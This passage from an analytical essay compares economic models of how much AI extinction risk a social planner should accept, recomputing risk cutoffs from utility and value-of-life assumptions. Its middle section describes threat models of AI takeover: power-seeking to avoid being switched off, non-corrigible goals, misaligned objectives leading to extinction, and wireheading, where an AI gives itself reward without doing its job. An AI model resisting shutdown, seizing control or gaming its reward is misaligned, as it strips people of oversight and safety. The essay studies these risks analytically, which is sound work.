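| γ | Deaths unchanged | Deaths halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 91% | 99% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 91.0% |

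The results for 10% growth are very similar. With γ at 3, a patient planner would refuse a 1% chance of extinction in exchange for infinite wealth, but would accept a 90% chance if the death rate also fell by half a percentage point.

### Is the 90% really about longer lives?

The planner accepts a 90% chance of extinction mainly for the sake of the additional people who would live if AI lowered the death rate. In this model, births each year are a fixed share of the population, so when fewer people die each year, the population grows faster forever. With AI and an effective discount rate of 0.05%, half of all welfare lies more than 1,386 years in the future. By then, growing half a percentage point faster each year would have made the population about 1,000 times as large as it would have been without AI. The additional people's lives would be worth having even if they lasted no longer than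 ours.

Jones anticipated this objection and answered it with examples in which population growth doesn't speed up permanently. In the September 2023 draft, Jones imagined a world that lasts 10,000 years, where a million people are born each year. A death rate of 1% leads to a population of 100 million, and a rate of 0.5% leads to 200 million. With no discounting, the cutoff is close to one half, and it is 49.5% if the population starts at 100 million and takes time to grow.

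The November working paper has a simpler example, in which a constant number of people are born each year and each lives for a fixed number of years. Doubling lifespans doubles the population at any time, so a planner who adds up everyone's utility would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. Jones concludes that the higher population growth is not important to the result.

These examples show that longer lives can justify very large risks without a population explosion. The cutoff in both is about 50%, so they don't support the 90% figure. The November paper is also worded a little more cautiously. It refers only to "large existential risks", whereas the September draft suggested that mortality gains might make any risk short of certain disaster worth bearing.

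Even the 50% depends on counting total welfare. Houlden points out a well-known problem with this: the planner would repeatedly accept coin flips between extinction and slightly more than twice the total welfare. Humanity would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of surviving ten flips. He also adds population growth to Jones's first model. If the AI makes the population grow at a rate n while it runs, the planner continues as long as (h − n) × v(c) is below g. When n is at least as large as the hazard h, this product is never positive, so the planner never stops, even with bounded utility.

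### The revised model

The main tables are identical in the September and November 2023 versions, but Jones later rebuilt the second model. In the version that Houlden summarised in 2024, Jones adds up each generation's lifetime utility. People discount their own future at one rate, and the planner discounts the welfare of later generations at another. The working paper used a single rate for both, so making the planner more patient towards future generations also changed how much people valued their own old age.

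Houlden gives a cutoff of 25% for an AI that brings a singularity and raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, when people discount their own lives by 1% a year. With a death rate of 1%, a lifetime at the utility ceiling is worth 1/(1% + 1%), or 50 years of utility. With a death rate of 0.5%, it is worth 1/(1% + 0.5%), or 66.7 years. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 50/66.7.

If the number of births is the same with and without AI, the planner's discount rate doesn't affect this ratio, because it applies equally to both worlds. For a planner who is patient towards later generations, the cutoff is then 25%, compared with more than 90% in the working paper. If people didn't discount their own lives either, the cutoff would be 50%, as in the example with fixed lifespans.

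In the 2025 talk, which cites the published version of the paper, Jones put the acceptable risk for halving mortality at 25%, slightly below the 26.5% and 29% in the working paper. The 25% figure is much easier to defend than 90% because it reflects how much people value living longer themselves.

Jones still assumes that medicine never improves without AI. He holds the death rate in that case at 1% forever, although death rates have fallen for a long time without superintelligence. Suppose ordinary medicine would also cut the death rate to 0.5%, but a century later than AI. In the working paper's model, with γ at 2 and low discounting, the singularity cutoff would drop from 91% to about 39%, and most of what remained would come from a permanently larger population. In the revised model with equal births, only the generations who lived before medicine caught up would gain anything. If a planner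 weighted every future generation equally, those few generations would have almost no effect on the total, and the cutoff would fall towards zero again.

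## Growiec and Prettner's models: immediate, delayed and mounting danger

Jones's yes-or-no model puts all the danger at the moment society adopts the AI. Growiec and Prettner also consider extinction on a known later date, extinction that may come after 50 years, and a danger that grows with the economy. They start by working out how humanity could end up in each situation.

### Four steps to extinction

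Their decision tree has four branching points, each with its own probability:

- p1: transformative AI arrives by a chosen date
- p2: the AI takes over the most important decisions
- p3: its goals are misaligned from the start
- p4: its goals are aligned at first, but the AI is non-corrigible, meaning that nobody can correct those goals if they later turn out to be wrong

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Extinction can follow from goals that are wrong at the start or from goals that go wrong later, so

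p(doom) = p1p2p3 + p1p2(1−p3)p4

P(doom) is AI researchers' slang for the chance that AI ends humanity. If all four probabilities are 0.5, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, so p(doom) is about 19%. The other possible outcomes are that transformative AI doesn't arrive (50%), that it arrives without a takeover (25%), and that a takeover goes well (6%).

The same formula can be written as p1p2 × (1 − (1−p3)(1−p4)), which shows that surviving a takeover requires avoiding two failures, whose probabilities are p3 and p4. If researchers could guarantee that an AI started out with the right goals, p3 would be zero, but p(doom) in this example would fall only from 19% to 12.5%.

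Growiec and Prettner chose values for the four probabilities that reproduce public estimates of p(doom), such as those of the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The people named in their table did not choose these values, and many other combinations would fit equally well. For example, a p(doom) of 19% also results if transformative AI and a takeover are both certain and p3 and p4 are 10% each.

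The choice matters because a planner deciding whether to allow a takeover needs to know the risk if one happens. That risk is 75% when all four probabilities are 0.5, but 19% in the other example. Published estimates of p(doom) therefore aren't directly comparable with the risks a planner would accept.

### Does explosive growth require a takeover?

No branch of the tree combines explosive growth with human control, because the decisions of managers, politicians and generals would hold back an otherwise automated economy.

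Growiec and Prettner expect people to hand these decisions to AI. Companies that wait for human decisions lose business to faster competitors, and armies face even stronger pressure to delegate. A capable AI may also seek power, since almost any goal is easier with more resources and no risk of being switched off. They expect a takeover to be permanent, because AI would keep improving much faster than people could.

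There is some historical support for the bottleneck. Growiec (2024), in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, observes that world output doubles every 20 to 30 years, while the capacity to store, send and process digital data doubles every two or three years. He attributes the gap to the limits of past software, which left essential thinking to people. But the gap could also mean that most of the extra data had little value.

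The argument is weaker where it moves from tasks that machines can't do to tasks that people choose to keep. In *Industry 4.0?* (Growiec, 2023), people and software are complements only if machines never learn to do some essential cognitive tasks, and Growiec says nobody knows yet whether such tasks exist. Decisions that people keep by choice may slow the economy much less than tasks that machines can't do. Approving a thousand power stations need not take a hundred times as long as approving ten, and AI could do all the preparation.

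Even with a bottleneck, the economy can grow a lot before reaching its limit. Suppose people keep decisions that account for 1% of GDP, and everything else becomes free. By the ceiling formula for complementary tasks, output could still rise about sevenfold if the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, and 100-fold if it is 0.5. At 30% growth a year, reaching those ceilings would take about eight and 18 years. Human control therefore rules out permanent growth of 30%, but a planner with bounded utility may not need it. With γ at 1.5, a sevenfold rise in consumption closes more than 60% of the gap between today's utility and its upper bound.

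*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), by Catalini, Hui and Wu, describes a different bottleneck. More computing makes it cheaper to automate a task, but checking the result still takes scarce experts and slow feedback. Firms respond by using AI without checking its work, so deployment doesn't slow and hidden risks build up. This supports the prediction that competition will push people aside. It also suggests that people could lose control gradually, through many small cuts to supervision, while still formally making the decisions.

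The social planner, however, doesn't face the competition that constrains companies and governments. The planner could require everyone to keep people in charge, accepting slower growth in return for safety. The welfare calculations leave this option out and compare a takeover only with ordinary growth of 1.75% a year.

### Five ways for an AI to fail

Growiec and Prettner write each failure as an optimisation problem, in which a powerful AI pursues a stated target as well as it can. An aligned AI would maximise

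∫ e^(−ρt) × u(C(t)) dt

subject to

dK/dt = Y − C − wK

where C is what people consume, Y is output, K is the stock of machines and w is the rate at which machines wear out. The second equation says that the economy invests whatever people don't consume. Each failure changes the target or what happens while the AI pursues it.

| Failure | What the AI maximises | Result for people |
|---|---|---|
| It values another good, X | u(X) | Immediate extinction |
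| Its target leaves out something people need, C₂ | u(C₁) | Extinction once it can stop providing C₂ |
| Its target includes something lethal, X | u(C, X) | Extinction once it produces X |
| It overlooks side effects | u(C), with no spending on safety | A rising extinction hazard |
| It stops working | u(C), until it stops | Collapse, and possibly extinction |

In the first case, the resource equation becomes dK/dt = Y − X − wK. Human consumption no longer appears in the problem, so the AI has no reason to spend anything on it. X could be paperclips, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, or the words of a novel that a language model writes endlessly.

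The second case requires only an incomplete description of what people need. Suppose they need both C₁ and C₂, but the target includes only C₁. The resource equation is then dK/dt = Y − C₁ − C₂ − wK, where C₂ uses up output and adds nothing to the AI's score. The AI does best by reducing C₂ to zero. C₂ could be fresh water, oxygen or a survivable air temperature. If the AI can't yet produce C₁ without C₂, people live well until it invents a way to do so.

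In the third case, the description is too broad. The AI counts X as something good for people, although it kills them. For example, X could be a new drug that brings bliss, which nobody had thought to exclude when the AI's goals became fixed. If X is a luxury that the AI starts producing only once the economy is rich enough, this failure is also delayed. Nothing would look wrong in the meantime, because the AI would be providing plenty of everything else.

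In the fourth case, the danger has no set date. Growth may make a catastrophic war more likely, build up pollution, or leave people without purpose in a world they no longer run. In Aschenbrenner's model, people notice such dangers and spend more on safety as they get richer. An AI whose goals became fixed before anyone discovered the danger might never respond this way.

The fifth case is the least certain to cause extinction. An AI might find a way to give itself unlimited reward without doing its job, which AI researchers call wireheading. People would then depend on factories and computers they could neither understand nor operate. Growiec and Prettner say humanity's ability to recover would depend on the state of the world at that point.

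An AI that avoids all five failures could still produce a world that many people would hate. If it maximised total utility, it might create an enormous population of people whose lives were barely worth living. If it maximised average utility, it might keep the population small, by means ranging from birth control to killing. Both targets are standard in economics, where they do little harm because no real planner has the power to pursue them fully.

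### How much danger the planner accepts

To compare these dangers with the benefits, Growiec and Prettner use the utility function

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ)

where C is consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive. Utility is zero at that minimum and also zero after death. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling of 1/(γ−1).

Growiec and Prettner's main case has a γ of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year after a takeover. The growth rate is optimistic. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses 30% as the threshold for explosive growth and asks how likely the world economy is to pass it by 2100.

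The table shows the greatest danger the planner would accept in the main case and for two other values of γ. The third row also includes a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction. In the last row, the hazard rises with consumption but levels off.

| Danger | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction, earliest acceptable date | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |
| Immediate extinction, highest acceptable chance | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
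| Non-corrigible AI that causes extinction after 50 years, highest acceptable chance | 100% | 1.2% | None |
| Rising hazard, highest acceptable long-run level | 1.7% a year | 0.009% a year | 0.00004% a year |

The paper misprints 0.28% as 0.0028% in one sentence, but the detailed results and the summary both give 0.28%.

Risk aversion matters far more here than in Jones's model. Raising γ from 1 to 1.5 reduces the acceptable immediate risk from almost 1 in 2 to about 1 in 360. With γ at 1.5, people today are already within half a percent of the utility ceiling, so even enormous wealth would add almost nothing to their utility.

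The figures in the middle column all correspond to losing about 0.28% of the value of the future. Because utility hardly rises with consumption, every year is worth about the same before discounting. At a discount rate of 3%, the years after year 196 together make up e^(−0.03×196), or 0.28%, of the value of the future. The years after year 50 make up 22%, so a 1.2% chance of losing them is also an expected loss of about 0.28%. A constant hazard of 0.009% a year reduces the value of the future by roughly 0.009/3, or 0.3%.

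The planner would therefore accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone in 200 years, but refuse one with a constant extinction hazard of 0.01% a year, under which humanity could expect to last 10,000 years. At a 3% discount rate, the planner cares mostly about the next few decades, when the first AI is completely safe and the second is already slightly dangerous. The earliest acceptable date for certain extinction is 196 years away at that rate, 613 years at 1% and 3,567 years at 0.2%. With no discounting, the planner would reject certain extinction on any date, because an endless future would be worth infinitely more than a finite one.

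For immediate risks, Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient planner would accept more danger because the benefits of growth last a long time. Their results support this when γ is 1. Reducing the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% then raises the acceptable risk from 34% to 88%. But when γ is 1.5, the same reduction lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. Patience also lowers the acceptable risk in Jones's model when utility is bounded.

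The assumed growth rate also matters much less when utility is bounded. Raising growth under AI from 10% to 40% a year increases the acceptable immediate risk from 20% to 53% if γ is 1, but only from 0.18% to 0.30% if γ is 1.5.

The planner would be more cautious if AI under human control were also an option. If controlled AI allowed safe growth of 5% a year, the highest immediate risk worth taking for 30% growth would fall from 0.28% to 0.17% when γ is 1.5, and from 45% to 40% when γ is 1.

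### When the danger keeps growing

If an AI overlooks the side effects of growth, the hazard could keep rising without limit. Growiec and Prettner test a mild version of this, in which

h(t) = ε × log C(t)

and ε measures how dangerous growth is. When consumption grows by 30% a year, its logarithm rises by a constant 0.3 a year, so the hazard rises in a straight line while consumption explodes.

Extinction is certain in the end, and the model gives a formula for how long humanity can expect to last. If consumption starts at the survival minimum, its logarithm is zero, so the hazard starts at zero and reaches εgt after t years, where g is the growth rate. Adding up the yearly hazards gives εgt²/2, and the probability of surviving to year t is e^(−εgt²/2). The expected lifespan is the sum of these probabilities over all future years, which is

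√(π/(2εg))

With ε at 0.001 and 30% growth, this comes to 72 years. At 5% growth it would be 177 years, so faster growth brings extinction sooner.

But people today consume far more than the survival minimum. The published results imply a starting level about 47,000 times that minimum, probably because the calculation measures consumption in dollars. From that level, the hazard starts at 1.1% a year instead of zero, and the expected lifespan falls from 72 years to 47.

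With γ at 1, the planner accepts an ε of up to 0.00087, at which humanity would survive for about 52 years on average. With γ at 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's numerical method found no acceptable ε, and they conclude that the planner should never develop the AI. An approximate calculation with the same inputs gives a cutoff of about 0.000004, which was too small for their method to find, so "never" is slightly too strong. At that cutoff, the hazard would start at about 0.004% a year, so in practice the planner would require an almost perfectly safe AI.

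### Infinite welfare

Growiec and Prettner also try a γ of 0.7, which produces non-numeric entries. If γ is below 1, utility eventually grows at a rate of (1−γ)g, and total discounted welfare is finite only if the discount rate is higher than that. With γ at 0.7 and growth of 30%, utility grows by 9% a year. This exceeds a discount rate of 3%, so the value of a successful takeover is infinite.

The entries depend on which futures have infinite value:

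- "AI" means that only the future with AI does. Any chance of an infinite benefit is worth more than a finite alternative, so the planner would accept a 99.99% risk of extinction.
- "No AI" means that ordinary growth already leads to infinite welfare, because the discount rate is only 0.2%. Certain extinction on any date would leave a finite total, so the planner refuses.
- "Not defined" means that both futures have infinite value, and the model can't rank them.

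In the results for non-corrigible AI, "no AI" can also mean that the fixed 0.003% chance of immediate extinction is by itself more than the planner would tolerate. This is the case when γ is 2, so no chance of later extinction is acceptable at that value.

The infinite values come from assuming that exponential growth lasts forever. Stopping the calculation after 1,000 years would make every total finite, but with a γ of 0.7, growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, more than 99% of that total would come from the last century. By then, consumption would have multiplied by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. These entries are therefore a poor guide to how much risk a real society should take.

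### Assumptions behind the numbers

Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that they assume growth rates and keep them constant, so their framework can't show how fast an economy with AI should grow. They also assume a constant discount rate, although medical progress that lengthened lives might make people more patient.

Another limitation they mention is that γ measures both how much people dislike gambles and how little they value being richer later than they are now. Someone might refuse most gambles and still care a great deal about future prosperity, but in this model a high γ also makes future growth nearly worthless. Economists have utility functions that separate the two attitudes, and Growiec and Prettner leave these for later work.

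It is also unclear whose risk aversion the planner should use. Growiec and Prettner cite evolutionary research suggesting that people should be more averse to a risk that everyone shares than to separate individual risks, which would favour more caution. But they also suggest that a γ of 1 could represent a planner who partly gives in to the more risk-tolerant leaders of AI companies and to competition between them. That makes the 45% partly a prediction of how society will behave, and so a poor basis for deciding what to do.

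The calculations assign zero value to every future in which the AI has the wrong goals. This is right for extinction, but Growiec and Prettner also use "doom" for futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. If some of those lives were worth living, the planner could accept a somewhat higher chance of misalignment.

They also leave out the possibility that AI would protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which they consider much smaller than the threat from misaligned AI. But the acceptable risk in their main case is so low that even small dangers matter. They roughly estimate that humanity would survive at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural risks, and that human-made weapons might shorten this by a factor of ten or a hundred. Suppose the result is 10,000 years, or a hazard of 0.01% a year. If an aligned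 AI removed that hazard, the acceptable immediate risk would rise from 0.28% to about 0.6%, so the planner would value that small improvement in safety more than the whole growth explosion.

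## Why published risk tolerances differ so much

If γ is 2 and AI raises growth to 10% a year, Jones's planner accepts a one-off extinction probability of up to 4.9%. With the same γ, the same growth rate and a discount rate of 3%, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts no more than 0.00085%. The first figure is more than 5,000 times the second, although both models use the same family of utility functions, give death a utility of zero and compare AI with ordinary growth.

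Neither paper compares the two sets of assumptions. The new calculation below puts both into one formula and shows that the gap comes from the value of a year of life.

### One formula for both models

When γ is above 1, the risk cutoff in both models is

δ* = (q₀ − q₁)/(1 + (γ−1)v − q₁)

where

q = d/(d + (γ−1)g)

Here v is the value of a life-year in years of current consumption, d is the effective discount rate and g is the growth rate. Utility today is below its ceiling, and q is the average share of that gap that remains over the discounted future. Growth without AI gives q₀, and growth with AI gives q₁. The numerator is the welfare that AI adds, and the denominator is all the welfare that extinction would destroy.

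With Jones's values, q₀ is 0.5 and q₁ is 0.17, so the cutoff is 0.33/6.83, or 4.9%. When γ is exactly 1, utility has no ceiling and the formula becomes

δ* = (g₁ − g₀)/(d × v + g₁)

where g₀ is growth without AI and g₁ is growth with it.

### Two very different values of life

Jones takes v from what Americans pay to avoid small risks of death, and sets it at 6 whatever the value of γ. Growiec and Prettner don't choose v directly. They give zero utility to a person who consumes the minimum needed to survive, so v depends on how far today's consumption, C₀, is above that minimum:

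v = (C₀^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ−1)

or log C₀ if γ is 1. They don't report C₀, but their results reveal it. With γ at 1, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 1.75% or 30%, their cutoff is 45.36%. The formula gives that answer only if v is 10.76, which makes C₀ about 47,000.

As a check, setting γ to 2, the discount rate to 3%, growth to 10% and C₀ to 47,000 gives a cutoff of 0.401/47,000, or 0.00000853, which matches another entry in the published results.

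The table shows what a C₀ of 47,000 implies for the value of life. The last column multiplies v by $40,000 of yearly consumption and by 40 remaining years. Jones does the reverse, dividing $10 million by both figures to get a v of 6.

| γ | v in Jones | v implied by Growiec and Prettner | Implied value of a statistical life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 11 | $17 million |
| 1.5 | 6 | 430 | $690 million |
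| 2 | 6 | 47,000 | $75 billion |

The first row is within a factor of two of the usual American figure, but the others are far outside the range that people's behaviour supports. These values also explain why risk aversion seems to matter so much more in Growiec and Prettner's results than in Jones's. Raising γ in Jones's model changes only the benefit of getting richer, while in Growiec and Prettner's it also raises the value of staying alive, from 11 years of consumption to 47,000.

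Three changes turn Jones's cutoff of 4.9% into the other paper's. Raising the discount rate from 2% to 3% increases the cutoff to 5.5%, and lowering growth without AI from 2% to 1.75% increases it again, to 5.9%. Raising v, the value of a life-year, from 6 to 47,000 then reduces it to 0.00085%. The difference in v therefore accounts for more than the whole gap, because the other two changes raise the cutoff.

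Setting utility to zero at the survival minimum is reasonable, but this minimum is too low. If average consumption is $40,000, a C₀ of 47,000 means that a person could survive on 85 cents a year. With a minimum of $1,000 a year, C₀ would be 40, and the cutoff in Growiec and Prettner's main case (γ at 1.5, 30% growth) would be about 10% instead of 0.28%. With a minimum of $2,500, v would be 6, as in Jones's model, and the cutoff would be 16%.

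Setting v to 6 also changes the results for delayed extinction. The planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 63 years after the AI took over, compared with 196 years in the published version. For an AI that might cause extinction after 50 years, the highest acceptable chance of extinction would rise from 1.2% to about 68%. The conclusion that AI must be almost completely safe therefore depends on valuing a year of life at hundreds of years of consumption.

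### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from Growiec and Prettner's main case with v set to 6, where the cutoff is 16%, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value in the 16% case | Cutoff at other values |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion (γ) | 1.5 | 59% at 1; 7.8% at 2; 3.2% at 3 |
| Value of a life-year (v) | 6 | 26% at 3; 8.9% at 12; 0.28% at 430 |
| Growth with AI | 30% | 6.6% at 5%; 11% at 10%; 19% if infinite |
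| Growth without AI | 1.75% | 22% at zero; 20% at 0.5%; 13% at 3% |
| Discount rate | 3% | 4.3% at 0.2%; 12% at 1%; 16% at 5% |

These cutoffs leave out any effect of AI on ordinary deaths, and including it would raise the cutoffs. In the table, the cutoff falls below 1% only when v is in the hundreds. Halving or doubling v, about as much as reasonable estimates differ, moves the cutoff between 9% and 26%. Forecasts of growth without AI affect the cutoff less than any of the other assumptions.

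Growth with AI affects risk tolerance a great deal if γ is 1, but much less if γ is higher. The table below holds v at 6 and the discount rate at 3%.

| Growth with AI | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 6.6% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 29% | 11% | 5.9% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 59% | 16% | 7.8% | 3.2% |
| Infinite | 100% | 19% | 9.0% | 3.6% |

With γ at 2, increasing growth from 5% to 10% raises the cutoff by 2 percentage points, while increasing it from 30% to infinity raises the cutoff by only about 1 point. For a planner with bounded utility, it therefore matters more whether AI raises growth to 5% or to 10% than whether growth settles at 30% or ends in a singularity. If γ is 1, the planner needs to know much more about the growth rate, because each further increase still makes a large difference.

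### When patience makes the planner bolder

Growiec and Prettner claim that a more patient planner accepts a higher immediate risk. This is always true when γ is 1. With v at 6 and 30% growth, for example, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the cutoff from 47% to 91%. The cutoff rises because faster growth puts the economy with AI further ahead each century, and a more patient planner gives distant centuries more weight. The claim also holds for γ below 1, as long as welfare is finite.

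When γ is above 1, a very patient planner sees the AI as only a small head start, as in Jones's model, while one who discounts very heavily cares little about growth of any kind. The cutoff is highest somewhere in between. If v is large, the peak comes at a discount rate of

(γ−1) × √(g₀ × g₁)

With growth rates of 1.75% and 30%, the tolerated risk peaks at a discount rate of 3.6% when γ is 1.5 and 7.2% when γ is 2. Setting v to 6 moves the first peak only slightly, to about 4%. Most of Growiec and Prettner's discount rates fall below the peak, where a lower discount rate reduces the tolerated risk.

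When γ is above 1, patience can still raise the cutoff if AI brings only modest growth. At 5% growth and a γ of 1.5, the cutoff peaks at a discount rate of 1.5%, so lowering the discount rate from 5% to 3% makes the planner accept slightly more risk. One of Growiec and Prettner's published cutoffs exaggerates this effect. For 5% growth and a discount rate of 1%, they give 0.17%, which repeats their figure for 10% growth, but the correct value is 0.11%.

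Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who come to fear extinction have a reason to discount the future more, since they are less likely to be around later. This weakens their motive to invest for the long term, including in safety, unless they believe a particular project would lower the danger. The higher discount rate hardly affects the decision to adopt AI, though. If an extra hazard of 1% a year from other causes raised the rate from 3% to 4%, the cutoff in the 16% case would change by less than half a percentage point.

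### What is known about risk aversion

The best summary of the evidence on γ puts it close to the value where these models' results are most sensitive to it. In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer risk aversion from how people's consumption changes with the returns on their investments. They corrected for publication bias, which raises the published average because studies with striking results are more likely to be published. After this correction, they found a mean of about 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. They also found that the values economists assume in their models are systematically higher than the estimates.

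With v at 6, 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction if γ is 0.9. The planner accepts a risk of up to 40% if γ is 1.1, and up to 0.6% if γ is 7. A planner who used estimates of γ from the economics literature would accept enormous risks, while one who used estimates from finance would have a cutoff between about 8% and less than 1%. Growiec and Prettner call 1.5 a realistic value, which is a defensible compromise, but the data do not rule out either extreme.

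The estimates also come from ordinary changes in income. At 30% growth, consumption would be about 20,000 times today's level after 33 years, and nobody has observed how much an extra dollar is worth to someone that rich. How much this matters depends on γ. Suppose that utility stopped rising once people consumed 100 times today's average. The cutoff would fall from 59% to 32% if γ is 1, but only from 16% to 15% if γ is 1.5, because people would already have gained nearly all the utility that wealth could give them.

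This makes the very high cutoffs at γ = 1 less trustworthy than the lower cutoffs at γ > 1. Almost half of the 59% depends on how people would feel about incomes at least 100 times today's.

### Is extinction worse than everyone dying separately?

The planner's objective treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would reject this equivalence.

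Growiec and Prettner work out when a person's risk of dying and humanity's risk of extinction are equivalent, using a model in which both risks are constant. If each is 1% a year, a selfish person discounts the future by their sum, 2% a year. Someone who values their descendants' lives as much as their own, in a family of constant size, discounts only by the 1% chance of extinction, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

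They also take the point of view of a gene, borrowing biologist Richard Dawkins's idea of the "selfish gene". A death removes a person's whole genome, while a birth passes on only about half of it, so births offset only about half of the deaths. In the same example, the discount rate is then about 1.5%.

How much worse extinction is than losing part of the population depends on whether the population recovers. In Jones's yes-or-no model, births are a fixed share of the population, so a population that loses a tenth of its people never catches up. If the number of births stayed the same, the loss would fade as new generations replaced the dead. A 10% chance of extinction would then be 1 + m/ρ times as bad as losing a tenth of the population, where m is the yearly death rate and ρ is the discount rate. With a death rate of 1%, it would be 1.3 times as bad at a discount rate of 3%, and 11 times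 as bad at 0.1%.

This is a good reason not to compare an extinction risk with a death toll, but it doesn't make the cutoffs wrong. The planner counts the welfare of every future generation that extinction would prevent. The objective omits any value beyond those lives, such as the survival of human history and culture. Growiec and Prettner mention this loss but also suggest that the past may matter only for what it offers to people who are alive.

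A planner who does value these things can add a penalty for extinction. In the 16% case, a penalty equal to the value of the future without AI would reduce the cutoff to 8.6%, and a penalty nine times that large would reduce it to 1.8%. Reaching the 0.28% that Growiec and Prettner published would require a penalty 66 times the value of the future without AI. Some people might accept this, but it is a moral position that needs a separate argument.

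Growiec and Prettner instead suggest treating any extra weight society gives to extinction as an addition to the discount rate. That works for a constant yearly hazard, which enters the objective in the same way as discounting, but not for an immediate, one-off danger. A planner who treats every chance of extinction as twice as large should halve the cutoff, whereas raising the discount rate from 3% to 5% leaves it at 16%.

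### Rich and poor, and who decides

A single cutoff also leaves out large differences between richer and poorer people. If γ is 1.5 and utility is set so that v is 6 for an American with average consumption of $40,000, then v is 2 for someone who consumes $10,000 and 14 for someone who consumes $160,000. If AI raised everyone's growth rate from 1.75% to 30%, the poorest would accept a 33% chance of extinction, the middle one 16% and the richest 7.8%.

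The planner can deal with this by adding up everyone's welfare. In a society with equal numbers of these three kinds of people, the cutoff is 19%. A model with one representative person who consumes their average income, $70,000, gives a cutoff of only 12%. Ignoring inequality makes the planner too cautious in this example because poorer people have the most to gain from growth.

That conclusion holds only if poorer people share in the growth. If the people who consume $10,000 kept getting 1.75% growth while the others got 30%, the cutoff for the whole society would fall from 19% to 8.9%. The distribution of the gains can matter as much as their size, but the risk models omit it. Growiec and Prettner discuss planners who care especially about the worst-off, but leave inequality out of their calculations.

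Growiec and Prettner expect political leaders and the heads of AI companies to make the decision, and these people may tolerate far more risk than the public. Suppose v is 6 for everyone, and a leader with a γ of 1 adopts an AI with a 30% chance of causing extinction. This raises expected welfare by 70% under the leader's utility function, but lowers it by 17% for members of the public with a γ of 1.5.

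This means the planner's γ should come from evidence about the whole population, though the planner's cutoff can still serve as a benchmark.

### From small risks to extinction

Estimates of v come from risks such as a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying at work, but the planner uses them to judge a chance of several percent that everyone dies. This is valid if the planner cares only about expected total welfare.

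Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, compared this standard planner with one who dislikes risks to the total. They studied climate change, in a model where pollution raises the yearly chance of an irreversible collapse. Their alternative planner adds up yearly utility until the collapse, calls the sum S, and maximises the expected value of

(1 − e^(−εS))/ε

where ε measures the aversion to risks to the total. This expression rises quickly at first and then levels off. Adding another thousand good years to a long future is worth little, but an early collapse is a disaster.

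The alternative planner doesn't discount future welfare just because it is in the future. But the planner's aversion to an early collapse makes consumption in the near future more valuable, which has much the same effect as discounting. As long as nobody could influence the danger, Bommier and colleagues could therefore choose ε so that both planners saved the same amount and faced the same interest rate in the long run. We could not then tell from data on saving and interest rates which planner better described society's preferences.

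The two planners disagree sharply when society can influence the hazard. If consumption and the annual hazard h are constant and the same for both, the alternative planner values a reduction in the hazard 1 + ρ/h times as much as the standard planner does, where ρ is the standard planner's discount rate before adding the hazard. With ρ at 1.5% and h at 0.1% a year, this is 16 times as much. In the climate simulation, switching to the alternative planner had about the same effect on policy as making the hazard 100 times as high.

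Applying the same idea to the AI decision changes the result just as much. Suppose γ is 2, v is 6, growth is 1.75% without AI and 30% with it, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. A standard planner with a total discount rate of 3% has a cutoff of 7.8%. The alternative planner, with ε set so that today's discount rate is also 3%, has a cutoff of about 0.25%, because this planner already expects a long future and sees little benefit in making it richer.

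Other ways of separating risk from time lead to the opposite result. *Risk Aversion and the Value of Life* (Cordoba and Ripoll, 2017) uses Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, which replace γ with one number for attitudes to risk and another for attitudes to being richer later. These preferences fit the evidence on the value of life more flexibly. In an earlier working paper, Cordoba and Ripoll argued for a risk aversion below 1 and a low willingness to shift consumption over time. The standard function can't combine the two, because the first requires a γ below 1 and the second a γ above 1.

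A simplified version shows what this would mean for AI. Suppose the planner values future wealth as if γ were 2, but has a risk aversion of only 5/6 when comparing whole futures, which makes v equal to 6. By this planner's standards, 30% growth is as good as a constant income 11 times today's, and ordinary growth is as good as a constant income 1.58 times today's. The cutoff is then

1 − (1.58/11)^(1/6)

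or about 28%. For an immediate singularity, this planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction, because the low risk aversion removes the ceiling on how good a future can be.

These three planners would make similar choices about ordinary saving, yet their cutoffs are 0.25%, 7.8% and 28%. Bommier and colleagues do not claim that their alternative is right. They note that it can favour policies that lower each individual's expected welfare to reduce the risk to society as a whole, and that economists disagree about whether this is ethical.

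## How much to spend on reducing the risk

The models discussed so far are about whether to adopt a dangerous AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be built anyway and asks how much income should be spent on making it safer. His main calculation gives 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, even though it counts only people alive today. This figure depends on a guess about how well safety spending works, and a mismatch of units makes it too high.

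### The spending rule

In the model, extinction can happen only at the end of a single period of about ten years. Until then, the planner divides income between consumption, c, and safety spending, z. V is the discounted welfare that people can expect from the rest of their lives if they survive.

One more dollar of safety spending costs u′(c) of utility today. If it lowers the extinction probability by a small amount D, it is worth D × V. The planner should keep spending until the two are equal:

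u′(c) = D × V

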